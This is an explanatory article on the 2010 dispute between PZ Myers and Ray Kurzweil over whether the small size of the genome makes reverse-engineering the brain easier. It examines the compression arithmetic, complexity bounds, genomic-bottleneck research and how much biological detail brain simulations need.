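# PZ Myers' critique of Ray Kurzweil in debates over reverse-engineering the brain

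## What did Kurzweil claim in 2010, and what did Myers object to?

In August 2010 the biologist PZ Myers and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in public about how soon anyone could reverse-engineer the human brain, and whether the small size of the human genome makes that job easier than it looks. Over about a week, Myers wrote two blog posts, and Kurzweil published an open letter between them. Myers was responding to a press report of a talk he had not attended. At least one version of the report had the wrong date, and readers have disagreed ever since about how much of his criticism applied to what Kurzweil had said.

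Kurzweil, who worked on pattern recognition and later became a principal researcher at Google, is best known for predicting the Singularity, a time when machine intelligence will dominate biological intelligence. Myers was an associate professor at the University of Minnesota, Morris, who specialized in developmental biology. He often wrote against creationism and religion on his blog, Pharyngula.

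Reverse-engineering the brain means studying it to understand how it works, well enough to build something that works on the same principles. A brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces the activity of brain tissue at a chosen level of detail. Whole brain emulation is more demanding because it means simulating one particular brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves as that brain would. Reverse-engineering need not involve simulation, since an engineer who understood the brain's principles might build a machine that uses them without simulating any tissue. The press report treated reverse-engineering and simulation as the same thing, and Myers followed the report.

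The genome is an organism's full set of DNA, a long sequence of chemical units called base pairs. Development, or ontogeny, is how a fertilised egg becomes an organism through interactions among genes, cells and surroundings. Kurzweil uses "innate design" to mean the brain's organisation apart from what it learns, though his critics dispute that anyone can separate the two. In his genome-information argument, he claims that this innate design cannot be very complex because the genome that produces it holds little information.

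### The report and its arithmetic

Kurzweil spoke on 14 August at the Singularity Summit, a conference on artificial intelligence and the future of technology. *Wired* wrote up his forecast and the technology site Gizmodo carried the story. The science writer John Rennie (2010), in *How to Build a Brain Wrong*, quoted much of the *Wired* text on 17 August. In that text Kurzweil expects people to reverse-engineer the brain, and so be able to simulate it, in perhaps two decades. The simulation would need a supercomputer with at least 36.8 petaflops of speed (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second) and 3.2 petabytes of memory. How much software would it need? About a million lines of code, Kurzweil reckoned, and the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed. The sum went like this:

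- 3 billion base pairs × 2 bits each = 6 billion bits
- 6 billion bits ÷ 8 = about 800 million bytes (strictly 750 million)
- after removing redundancy and compressing = about 50 million bytes
- half of that for the brain = 25 million bytes
- 25 million bytes at 25 bytes a line = 1 million lines of code

The 25 bytes a line does not appear in the report; it falls out of dividing the last two numbers.

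The first step is correct. Each position in the sequence holds one of four bases, so specifying it takes two bits, as a reader explained in the Slashdot thread that CmdrTaco (2010) opened as *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Some critics got even this step wrong. One of them, in *whoops, ray manages to do it again…* (2010) on the blog Weird Things, allowed two bytes for each of 6 billion bases, arrived at roughly 12 billion bytes, and conceded three days later that two bits were enough.

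The later steps are less well supported. Lossless compression shortens repeated stretches so that a computer can restore the original exactly. The genome does have repeats, but the 50 million figure is Kurzweil's estimate, and the report includes neither his method for reaching it nor a reason for assigning half of the total to the brain. The final step also assumes that a byte of DNA accomplishes about as much as a byte of program code, and most of the technical dispute is about this assumption.

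Kurzweil had been using the argument for at least nine years. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), a reply to the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, he estimated the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes, starting from the same 800 million. (Kurzweil dated the text 29 July 2001, and the website Edge ran it under the date 4 August.) The 23 million covers the whole genome, so it should be compared with the 50 million of 2010 rather than the 25 million. The estimate had more than doubled. A factor of two does little harm to an argument about orders of magnitude, but it suggests that nobody should treat the compressed size as a measurement.

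The essay also makes clear, as the 2010 report did not, that Kurzweil did not think the genome lists the brain's wiring. He wrote that a description of the brain's connections would take a million times more data than the genome contains. He explained that the genome specifies processes that begin with a good deal of randomness and then organise themselves, and that experience later reshapes the connections. The million lines were therefore never supposed to describe an adult brain with its memories and skills. In the 2010 report too, as Rennie noted, Kurzweil said that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until someone trained it. Rennie found this the most infuriating part of the article because it seemed to him to concede that the hard part was missing.

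### Myers' first post

Myers' *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* appeared on 17 August, and Gizmodo reprinted it. A fair amount of it is abuse. Myers calls Kurzweil a kook and "just another Deepak Chopra for the computer science cognoscenti".

Myers objected to the report's statement that the design of the brain is in the genome, which he took to be Kurzweil's fundamental premise and called utterly false. In his account, the genome contains molecular tools, along with regulatory sequences that make cells responsive to a complex environment. The brain takes shape during development as cells interact, and the result depends on the history of a few hundred billion cells as well as on their DNA. For programmers, he described the genome as the data and development as the program.

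Myers wrote that to get a brain simulator out of a genome, Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development. Before that, he would have to work out how each protein folds and how it interacts with tens of thousands of others, which biologists learn by experiment and could not calculate from the sequence. Myers used two brain proteins as examples. He also predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to give a computer a single unknown protein sequence and get back a complete description of the protein's functions.

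### Kurzweil's letter and Myers' second post

Kurzweil replied in an open letter, which a reader was quoting in MetaFilter's discussion thread *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010) by the morning of 20 August. He complained that Myers had relied on erroneous press reports of a talk he had not heard. Kurzweil wrote that he had given a timeline of two decades, and that the goal was to understand the brain's "basic principles of operation". He said he had mentioned the genome to answer theorists who thought that a system comparable to the brain would take trillions of lines of code. It was one of several arguments that the brain's design is simpler than that, not part of his plan for discovering the design. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* reproduced a passage in which he said the work would rest on molecular studies of individual neurons, scans of connection patterns, studies of how clusters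 of neurons function, and "many other approaches".

Kurzweil's main defence is that he was estimating the brain's complexity, not proposing a method for reverse-engineering it.

Myers answered on 21 August in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He said "I don't care" in response to the correction about the date. He accepted that Kurzweil was now clearly denying that the genome would supply the necessary information, but he thought the complexity estimate was also bogus, because development keeps adding information to what the genome supplies. He then pressed two complaints that his first post had barely touched. Kurzweil had given no measure of how much people already know about the brain or how much they still have to learn, and he had not explained the method.

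### Did Myers answer something Kurzweil never said?

Some readers defended Kurzweil before he had replied. Late on 17 August, a commenter in the Slashdot thread that CmdrTaco had opened said that the genome figure was an aside about how much repeated structure the brain must have, and that Kurzweil had never suggested deriving a working brain from DNA. After Kurzweil's letter came out, another Slashdot reader blamed the press for creating a straw man and Myers for reacting to it so fiercely. A third pointed out that the talk was not yet online, so people who hadn't attended could not easily have checked it.

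The mistake about the date is real. Gizmodo's introduction to Myers' post still gives 2020, with no correction notice, and the URL of its copy of the *Wired* story contains the words "likely by 2020". Yet the *Wired* text that Rennie quoted on 17 August gives a figure of two decades, and the headline was 2030 when a MetaFilter user linked to the story just after one the next morning. Either *Wired* had the later date all along and Gizmodo changed it, or *Wired* corrected the story within a day or so and Gizmodo kept the older text. The second seems more likely, since a site reprinting a story has little reason to change the number in its headline.

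Where did the ten years come from? Possibly from a mix-up with Henry Markram, the director of the Blue Brain Project, who had told the TED Global conference that a detailed, functional artificial human brain was possible within ten years, according to a BBC News report reposted on Lifeboat. A commenter under Myers' second post brought up a ten-year forecast by Markram too, though without connecting it to the *Wired* story, so the mix-up is only a guess. There is another possible source of confusion in Kurzweil's own timetable. In the 2001 essay on Edge he expected a thousand dollars' worth of hardware to match the brain by 2020, with the software following around 2030. He kept to roughly that schedule. When *Fortune* asked him in 2013 how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, he said he had "consistently said 2029", as O'Keefe (2013) reported in *Can we reverse-engineer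 the brain?*

Myers' claim that the date had never mattered to him is partly right. He said in the second post that he had already called it irrelevant, but the text on Gizmodo contains no such remark (he may have made it elsewhere). That text gives "within a decade" as Kurzweil's latest claim and uses 2020 as the deadline for the counter-forecast about proteins, which made Kurzweil look more reckless than he was. But the biological case against working out a brain from its genome would be just as strong if every 2020 in the post were changed to 2030. Rennie's response is good evidence for this, because he had seen the two-decade version and still endorsed Myers' rebuttal.

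Myers' error about Kurzweil's method is more serious. His remarks about simulating all of development, and about protein folding as the first step of Kurzweil's "clueless algorithm", are objections to a plan for computing a brain from DNA. Kurzweil had no such plan. His 2001 essay already described modelling the brain region by region from what neuroscientists find in it. Its main example is Lloyd Watts, who had built software models of more than a dozen regions that process sound. The essay mentions the genome only later, as a reason to think that the software need not be enormously complex. Myers' reading was understandable, since the news story moved straight from the genome to lines of code, but this part of his first post fails as a criticism of Kurzweil's strategy.

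The complaint about method in Myers' second post only partly repairs his case. A list of research areas explains little, but Myers' own proposal to study the brain through physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development explains hardly more. The two men more or less agreed on what scientists should do, but disagreed about how fast the work would go. Myers expected "a long hard slog".

The remaining objection, the missing baseline, does not depend on the press report. Suppose that knowledge of the brain doubles every two years. If people know a thousandth of what they need, they are about ten doublings, or 20 years, away; if they know a millionth, they are about 20 doublings, or 40 years, away. This is kinder to Kurzweil than Myers allowed, because a thousandfold error in the starting point adds only 20 years. But the doubling time is also an assumption. In 2001 Kurzweil had claimed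 a yearly doubling in the speed, cost-effectiveness and bandwidth of brain scanning, and better scans are not the same as better understanding. The neurologist Steven Novella (2010), in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, thought Myers too harsh overall but agreed with him on this point. Novella argued that the last tenth of the genome was about as hard to read as the first, whereas in problems such as speech recognition each further gain takes more work than the one before, which can cancel out exponential progress in the tools. He also noted that "basic" principles are vague enough for Kurzweil to claim success at almost any point.

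Even sympathisers were uneasy about the schedule. Futurismic's *Singularity slapfight* quoted the transhumanist writer George Dvorsky, who favoured reverse-engineering the brain but thought 2030 was uncomfortably soon. He guessed it would take 50 to 75 years, but admitted he had no real basis for the number.

Myers' criticism of the genome-information argument also still applies after the correction. The sentence that provoked him was a reporter's paraphrase, but Kurzweil stood by its substance. In his letter, Kurzweil wrote that the brain's design originally comes from the genome, along with a small amount of information from the epigenetic machinery, which regulates how cells use their genes. He repeated the figure of 50 million bytes and said it limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. Novella replied that no brain exists before that interaction,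 because the design itself takes shape through it.

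## Does a small genome mean that the brain's design is simple?

A small genome means that the brain's design is simple only in a limited sense. The genome's size limits one part of the information that goes into building a brain, and Myers was wrong to deny this. But Kurzweil wanted to estimate how much software a comparable machine would need, which also required knowing how much the cell contributes when it turns DNA into tissue. Neither he nor Myers had a figure for that.

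Kurzweil's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Without its repetition, the human genome holds about 50 million bytes.
2. Apart from what it learns, a brain gets its organisation from the genome.
3. So a description of that organisation needs no more than about 50 million bytes.
4. So the software for a comparable machine should be of about that size, rather than trillions of lines.

### Are there really only 50 million bytes?

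Losslessly compressing 750 million bytes to 50 million means storing each base in about 0.13 bits instead of two. In the 2001 essay on Edge, Kurzweil's example of redundancy was Alu, a sequence that recurs hundreds of thousands of times. But Alu is only about 300 bases long, so even a million copies make up just a tenth of the genome. Recognisable repeats of every kind make up about half. Deleting them all would only halve the total, and lossless compression can't delete them, because the copies have mutated and the compressed file has to record how each one differs. Compression programs designed for DNA typically need around 1.6 bits a base for human sequence, or about 600 million bytes, so Kurzweil's figure is too low by a factor of about twelve.

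Kurzweil's figure of 50 million bytes is a fair guess at the amount of functional DNA, though he gave the wrong reason for it. Much of the genome seems to do very little. Comparisons with other mammals suggest that natural selection has preserved roughly a tenth of the human sequence, which would be about 75 million bytes. Some biologists get a far larger share by counting any stretch with biochemical activity as functional, but activity is weak evidence that a sequence matters.

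The rest of the argument hardly depends on this. *Lost in translation*, a neuroscience paper on how far brains share an architecture, compares the genome's full 6 billion bits with a conservative estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> bits for the brain's synapses. By any of these figures, the genome is much too small to list the brain's connections one by one, as Kurzweil himself had said.

### The bound and its missing term

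The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a given language, that produces it. A billion digits of pi have low complexity because a short program can print them. A billion coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, since no program much shorter than the full list will reproduce them.

Let *b* be a complete description of a typical brain, and K(*b*) its complexity in some ordinary programming language. Then

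K(*b*) ≤ |G| + |D| + |E| + *c*

G is the compressed genome. D is an interpreter, a program that computes what cell chemistry and development do with a genome, starting from a fertilised egg. E is whatever input development needs from its surroundings, and *c* is a little code to join the parts. A program that produces a typical brain need be no longer than these four parts combined.

This bound is valid, but Kurzweil's figure covers only |G|. Neuroscientists have made the same omission. A contribution to *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size"* contrasts the zettabytes that some researchers expect to need for brain data with the roughly one gigabyte of genetic information in the embryonic cell. It cites the mathematician Gregory Chaitin for the rule that an object can't be more complex than the program and data that define its construction,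 and concludes that the brain must be many orders of magnitude simpler than the data suggest. But the rule applies to everything that goes into the construction, including the egg's considerable working chemistry as well as its DNA.

How much does the interpreter matter? Mathematicians can often ignore it. For any two programming languages A and B,

|K<sub>A</sub>(*x*) − K<sub>B</sub>(*x*)| ≤ *c*<sub>AB</sub>

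where *c*<sub>AB</sub>, the additive constant, is the length of a translator between the languages and doesn't depend on *x*. As *x* gets longer and more complex, the constant stops mattering. Kurzweil, though, was arguing about one genome of fixed size. If the interpreter takes 5 million bytes, the genome is a good guide to the total. If it takes 5 billion, the genome is a rounding error. A language with a single symbol for the whole of Wikipedia could encode Wikipedia in one symbol, and nobody would conclude that Wikipedia was simple.

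Programmers and others arguing about the exchange online in August 2010 soon raised this point. Some of Kurzweil's defenders thought that, without evidence either way, the best guess was that intelligence takes about as much computer code as DNA, just as an idea that takes twelve seconds to say in English should take about twelve in Swahili. The sceptics replied that human languages match in this way because similar people use them to talk about similar things, whereas DNA and computer code have no such common origin. The sceptics seem right, but their argument doesn't show that the brain is complicated. Cells fold proteins without any code for it, while computers easily multiply large numbers, which animals hardly ever do. Code to simulate the biology could make the program much longer than the genome, but a programmer who skipped the biology might be able to write a shorter one.

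A shorter interpreter can also take longer to run. The known laws of physics would probably fit in a fairly short program, so D might be short if it simulated an embryo atom by atom from a description of the egg. No computer could run that program, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time. An interpreter fast enough to be useful would need shortcuts for how proteins fold and how cells signal to each other, and those are the facts that Myers said biologists have to find by experiment. This is a decent reason to think that a usable D would be long.

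The central argument of *The Self-Assembling Brain*, by the neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger of the Free University of Berlin, is that the information in the genome has to unfold through a process that takes time and energy. The brain "knows no shortcuts", according to Princeton University Press's summary of the book. *What AI researchers can learn from the self-assembling brain* (TechTalks, 2021) explains that Hiesinger wants researchers to study how this information becomes a brain during growth, instead of looking only at the finished organ. If he is right, someone with the genome's complete, short description would still have to run the growth process to find out what it produces.

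Short programs can also be very hard to find. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, so there are 2<sup>200,000,000</sup> possible programs of that length, and no general method exists for finding the shortest one that does a given job. Kurzweil meant to study real brains, which avoids a blind search, but his predicted date then depends on how fast that research goes and very little on the genome's size.

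### Does development add information?

Myers argued in his second post that a seed of information can start a process in which later interactions keep adding more, so the size of the seed puts no upper limit on the complexity of the result. Taken literally, this is wrong. A program that prints pi takes an enormous number of steps, and the digits look as random as coin tosses, but the steps add almost nothing to the length of the shortest description of the output. Interactions between cells also add almost nothing if they follow from the genome, the egg and the laws of chemistry. New information, measured this way, has to come from outside the process or from chance.

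Myers drew an analogy with computer chips. He wrote that counting the transistors in an Intel processor doesn't reveal how little information it takes to create operating systems, games and Microsoft Word. Even a perfect emulator of the chip wouldn't include *Halo: Reach*, and nobody can buy the human operating system.

But Kurzweil had already excluded learned content from his estimate of the brain's innate design. Microsoft Word is like learned content because it came from programmers outside the chip, much as a child's vocabulary comes from other people. For the analogy to work, Myers needed to show that a substantial part of the brain's basic organisation also comes from outside. He asserted this but gave no example in the passage on the chip.

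Novella gave examples of how the brain's development depends on its surroundings, which include the body. The visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and binocular vision needs sight in both eyes. The motor system needs use against gravity, and the language areas need exposure to language. The environmental input E therefore shapes the brain's design as well as supplying memories.

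This is a good objection to Kurzweil's phrase about the brain before it interacts with its environment, but it weakens his estimate less. A builder doesn't have to write E into the program. A machine could have cameras and people to talk to, and if it then developed as a child does, Kurzweil would have what he wanted. The input also seems fairly generic. Children grow up among very different sights and languages, and nearly all of them learn to see and talk, so the design can't depend on the details of one upbringing. The practical difficulty may be a bigger problem than the extra information needed. As one sceptic pointed out in 2010, a team might raise an infant machine for years before discovering that it had left out something needed for language.

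Animal experiments give some support to Kurzweil's division between design and content. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and complexity. Mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Young rats form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, although what goes on the map depends on where they are. Zador adds that the line between innate and learned is not sharp. The mouse experiment rules out upbringing as the source of the difference, but not influences from the egg or the womb, because fostering starts after birth.

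Some of the 2010 sceptics thought that a large part of the design could lie outside the genome, and one noted that 50 million bytes is so small that the complexity of the womb might exceed it. Kurzweil's defenders answered that the womb mostly supplies nutrients and hormones, which keep a brain growing but don't specify how it works. They also argued that known epigenetic mechanisms carry little information from one generation to the next, and that the genome specifies the machinery behind them anyway. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) similarly argue in *The Genomic Code* that the mother's genome directs the making of the egg's proteins and the chemical marks on its DNA. The egg's separate contribution is therefore probably modest, but it isn't zero, because a genome can only make an egg with the help of an earlier egg.

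One critic went further and suggested that the far decimal places of the physical constants might hold design information, since small changes in them could have altered the course of evolution. That seems very unlikely to matter, because the constants are the same for a mouse and an octopus and so can't explain why their brains differ.

### Repeated modules, and which brain to describe

In his open letter, Kurzweil gave repetition as a second reason to think the brain's design is simple. He wrote that the cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times, and that the cortex repeats a more complex pattern-recognition module about a billion times. He said the connections also contain information, but he considered them highly redundant too.

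Myers agreed that the cortex has broad arrays of similar elements. But he said that each pyramidal neuron, a common type of cortical cell, is "as unique as a snowflake", and that the genome doesn't specify the differences. He wrote that identical neurons wouldn't make even a generic human brain, let alone Kurzweil's.

Those are separate targets. To describe a typical brain, a program needs neurons that differ in the right sort of way, and it can produce the differences with a random-number generator and a few rules about how much to vary. To describe Kurzweil's brain, it must reproduce his particular accidents of growth and everything he has learned. If R is the shortest record of all that,

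K(*b*<sub>Kurzweil</sub>) ≤ |G| + |D| + |E| + |R| + *c*

and R could be vastly larger than the genome. For whole brain emulation, then, the genome-information argument is close to useless. For reverse-engineering in general, the snowflakes matter much less, and Myers' remark that the genome leaves them unspecified counts in Kurzweil's favour. If development doesn't control a difference, a working brain probably doesn't depend on that exact difference.

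Novella made a stronger version of the objection. He argued that each copy of a module connects to other brain regions and to the body in its own way, and that those patterns carry meaning, so nobody can describe the cortex as one module and an instruction to repeat it. He allowed that Kurzweil might have a point about the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the visual field, but he thought this was the easiest case. He said nobody knew how a pattern of connections represents a word's sound, spelling and meaning.

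The size of a wiring diagram doesn't show whether the brain's design is simple. According to *Constructive connectomics*, a study of how axons find their targets, a plain encoding of a mouse's connections would take about 10 terabytes, which overstates what development has to specify because it allows for countless arrangements that no brain could grow into. *Lost in translation* concludes from the gap between genome and synapses that individuals can't share a great deal of the brain's functional architecture. The gap alone doesn't prove this, since a short rule can generate the same huge structure every time. The paper would also have to show that no such rule produces the architecture in question.

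### The genomic bottleneck

Since 2019, neuroscientists have built a research programme around the mismatch, which Zador called the "genomic bottleneck". He argued that most animal behaviour is innate, that the wiring behind it is too complex for the genome to specify explicitly, and that evolution must therefore have compressed that wiring into rules for building it.

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, compared the information needed to specify a brain's connections with the capacity of the genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, whose connections would fit in about 90,000 bits. Its genome holds about 200 million bits, so it could in principle list them all. The connections of the human cortex would need at least 10<sup>15</sup> bits, five or six orders of magnitude more than the human genome holds, which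 is close to Kurzweil's own ratio.

The team then tested whether a small "genome" can produce a capable artificial neural network. They gave every neuron in a large network a binary label, whose digits represent molecules on the cell's surface. A much smaller network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. In each cycle, the large network is trained on its task for a while, the small network learns to approximate the resulting connections, and the large network starts the next cycle from that approximation. For the image tasks, the team repeated this cycle 500 times, then measured how well the large network performed using the small network's approximation without further training.

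| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Accuracy with no further training | Accuracy of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

On the video game *BeamRider*, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. A simulated cheetah whose network had been compressed 4.9-fold did well from the start and ran normally, whereas cheetahs with uncompressed networks often learned to tumble or slide along on their backs. Compression for recognising digits gave no head start in recognising clothes, and on the photographs it raised the starting score but did not speed up later learning.

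This supports Kurzweil's view that a short description can yield a network with useful abilities, but it falls far short of showing that a brain fits in 50 million bytes. The best ratios are in the thousands, and the cortex would need hundreds of thousands or more. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that the smallest possible generator grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, but a generator of that size is not guaranteed to produce a capable network. Their ratios also include only the small network's parameters, not the code that interprets them, the labelling scheme or the layout of the large network. That omission is harmless here because the code is short and programmers know how to write it, but in an embryo the equivalent machinery is the main unknown. The researchers also found their compact descriptions by repeatedly training the full-sized network, so their method offers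 little shortcut to someone who doesn't have one yet.

Later models address some of the limits. In the original version, a given genome always produces the same connections. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a stochastic version that encodes a probability distribution for each connection and draws its strength at random from that distribution. This is closer to specifying a typical brain than a particular one.

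*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) bears directly on the argument about repeated modules. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues built networks from copies of one module of 20 to 80 neurons and gave them memory tasks, such as determining whether the last *n* binary digits contain an odd number of ones. Each new copy handles a longer stretch of digits. The wiring inside the modules could be identical, but earlier work had found that copying the links between modules didn't work, as Novella would have expected. With 80 neurons in a module, a network that handles 40 digits has 38 sets of links and about 243,000 link weights. A generator with three layers of 16 neurons, plus learned codes for the neurons and modules, produced working links. The generator's size stayed nearly constant as the task got harder, while the number of directly trained weights grew in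 proportion, though the saving was slight for the smallest modules. So connections can differ from copy to copy and still come from a short rule, at least in a small artificial network doing artificial tasks.

*Developmental Self-Construction and -Configuration of Functional Neocortical Neuronal Networks* reports a simulation that, unlike these generators, grows neurons in three-dimensional space. A gene network in a single precursor cell directs this growth, and the neurons wire themselves into circuits that can classify patterns and restore damaged ones. The model heavily simplifies the biology, so it demonstrates the principle but does not indicate how long an interpreter for a real embryo would be.

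Mitchell and Cheney offer what may be the best way to reconcile the two sides. They compare the genome to the compressed layer of a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress examples of something, such as horses, into a few variables and then generates new examples from them. Evolution compresses information into the genome, and development decodes it. They say the genome contains no picture of the finished organism and does not encode the physics and chemistry that development relies on, and that cells have to keep building new decoders as the embryo grows. Myers would probably agree with most of this, but not with their description of the genome as a store of information about the organism's form. They do accept that one could treat the genome and the egg together as the model.

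Neither Mitchell and Cheney nor Shuvaev and colleagues cite Myers or Kurzweil. Shuvaev and colleagues describe the mismatch as long recognised and cite work from as early as 1963, so the resemblance to the 2010 quarrel is not evidence that it influenced them.

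## Does an intelligent machine need the biological detail that Myers listed?

An intelligent machine does not need the biological detail that Myers listed, as AI systems built without simulating a brain have since shown. A brain simulation may need some of it, depending on what the simulation is for. A copy of one person's brain probably needs more, though nobody knows how much.

### Two proteins and their byte counts

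In his first post, Myers discussed two proteins that he said he had picked at random from a National Institutes of Health database. One of them, RHEB, is a chain of 184 amino acids, the units that make up proteins. It acts as a switch in the system that matches a cell's growth to its food supply. RHEB turns on mTORC1, a group of proteins that starts protein production when nutrients and growth signals are available, but it inhibits a related group, mTORC2. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring what happened to the others.

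FABP7 (fatty acid binding protein 7) has 132 amino acids and binds fatty acids. The database entry that Myers quoted mostly describes what switches its gene on. In the developing mouse brain, radial glial cells, which produce neurons and guide them into place, make FABP7 only if another protein can attach to a particular stretch of DNA beside the gene. Mice that lack two receptors of a signalling system called Notch make much less FABP7 in the forebrain. Nobody could have worked out how the gene is controlled from the protein's amino acids alone, because the attachment site isn't part of the protein.

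Myers wrote that Kurzweil would reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes of code and FABP7 to 8. He didn't explain these figures, but they fit a count of one byte per amino acid, divided by 16, which is the ratio of Kurzweil's 800 million bytes to his 50 million:

- RHEB: 184 ÷ 16 = 11.5 bytes
- FABP7: 132 ÷ 16 = 8.25 bytes

But Kurzweil's sixteenfold ratio was an average for the whole genome, and he expected the saving to come from repeated sequences. A single gene has few repeats to remove. Specifying one of 20 amino acids takes about 4.3 bits, so RHEB needs roughly 100 bytes and FABP7 roughly 70, before any saving from their resemblance to other proteins.

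All these figures measure only the sequence. How a cell uses RHEB depends on the rest of the cell's chemistry, which Kurzweil's estimate omits. The two proteins illustrate that omission well, and Myers would have done better to leave out the byte counts.

### The prediction for 2020

Myers correctly predicted that in 2020 no computer would be able to work out all of a protein's functions from its sequence. He was also right that biologists wouldn't have an experimental summary of every function and interaction of every protein involved in the brain. But his standard was very demanding, and software met a lower one almost exactly on his deadline.

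The lower one was protein folding, which Myers had called an essential first step. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the test proteins in an international contest about as accurately as laboratory methods could determine them. By 2022, DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the predictions to how proteins fit together with each other, DNA and smaller molecules.

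A protein's shape is only a clue to its function. RHEB resembles other proteins in the Ras family, so a program can guess that it is a molecular switch. It is much harder to tell from the sequence which pathway RHEB switches, or that it affects two related protein groups in opposite ways. Researchers test such guesses in a recurring contest, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation. In the third round, published in 2019, the best programs were clearly better at predicting a protein's chemical activity than at predicting the biological process it serves.

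Better programs can narrow this gap, but they need more than the sequence. Myers pointed out that a protein's effects also depend on the state of the other proteins in its cell and in neighbouring cells. In Myers (2015), *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation*, he wrote that biologists could read the letters of a genome perfectly well but were nowhere near explaining in detail how those letters become a cell.

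### How much detail does a simulation need?

The difficulty of understanding proteins matters to a brain simulation only if the simulation has to include them. Myers wrote that nobody could simulate a whole brain without knowing "precisely and in complete detail" how the protein RHEB works, but he gave no argument for this.

Whether Myers was right depends on whether the brain has scale separation, meaning that its large-scale behaviour barely depends on its small-scale details. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term in their 2008 roadmap to whole brain emulation for the Future of Humanity Institute. A programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking the bits in its memory, without modelling the currents in its transistors. Turbulent fluids lack this separation because small disturbances keep affecting the larger flow. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that whole brain emulation is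 infeasible if the brain has no suitable scale below which details can be ignored.

They listed eleven levels of detail. The middle ones are the most relevant here, and each includes everything in the level above it in the table:

| Level | What the model adds |
|---|---|
| 4 | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
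| 7 | Concentrations of proteins and activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Distribution of those complexes within the cell |

In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two thought level 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Models include proteins such as RHEB only from level 7, so most participants didn't expect to need to track them. The poll is weak evidence, because the group was small and already interested in brain emulation.

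Simulations of fruit fly brains provide better evidence. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes a 2024 simulation by Philip Shiu and colleagues that gave every neuron the same electrical properties. They took the strength of each connection from a wiring map and multiplied it by a single constant, which they set by trial and error. The model did not represent proteins, yet activating its sugar-sensing neurons produced simple feeding responses. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), including Shiu, write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that whole-brain fly models have successfully predicted neural responses involved in feeding and grooming.

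This shows that a simulation can do something useful without complete molecular detail, but not that the same shortcut would work for a person. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly brain to another and accounts for a lot of the brain's function, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex.

RHEB is a good reason to include some molecular biology. Long-lasting memories depend on new protein, and RHEB helps control its production. Mutations in either of two genes that normally restrain RHEB cause tuberous sclerosis, a disease that often causes epilepsy and autism. A simulation of that disease would have to represent RHEB's pathway somehow. A simulation of a few seconds of ordinary brain activity could probably leave the pathway out, and one that had to learn for months might replace it with a rule for when a change in a synapse becomes permanent. To write that rule,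 researchers would need to know how the pathway affects synapses, but they wouldn't need to know everything about RHEB. FABP7 may be easier to omit. Mice without the gene survive, although they are more anxious and form stronger fear memories.

Nobody yet knows reliably which biological details a modeller can omit. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question. The details they consider include specific proteins, glial cells, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. Most current models leave out neuromodulation.

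### Copying one particular brain

Whole brain emulation makes the question harder because the copy has to keep one person's memories and habits. The usual proposal is to preserve a dead brain, slice it thinly, scan the slices and build a simulation from the scans. Myers attacked this proposal in *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012), after the blogger Chris Hallquist recommended Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap.

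Myers knew a good deal about the first step because he had used electron microscopes to study zebrafish brains. Even these brains, only a few hundred microns long, were hard to preserve. Chemical fixatives take hundreds of milliseconds to work, and the tissue starts to degenerate in that time. Slamming a specimen against a block cooled with liquid helium takes about a tenth of a millisecond, but it preserves tissue excellently only within 5 microns of the surface. By 20 microns down, ice crystals have disrupted the cells. Myers saw no way to do this with a 1.5-kilogram human brain.

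Sandberg and Bostrom had already said that existing fixation methods probably weren't good enough. Three years after Myers' post, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, a participant in the 2007 workshop, thought an adequate method finally existed. In *Ken Hayworth's personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth (2015) wrote that aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the brain chemically before cooling it for storage, could demonstrably preserve the brain's synaptic connections for centuries. If he was right, Myers was too pessimistic about preserving these connections.

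But Myers said a scan would have to record much more than the wiring, including the epigenetic state of every cell nucleus, rare molecules in every dendritic spine (the tiny bumps where many synapses form), molecules in transit through the cell, and the concentration of every ion in every compartment. A method that preserves connections doesn't preserve all of these details.

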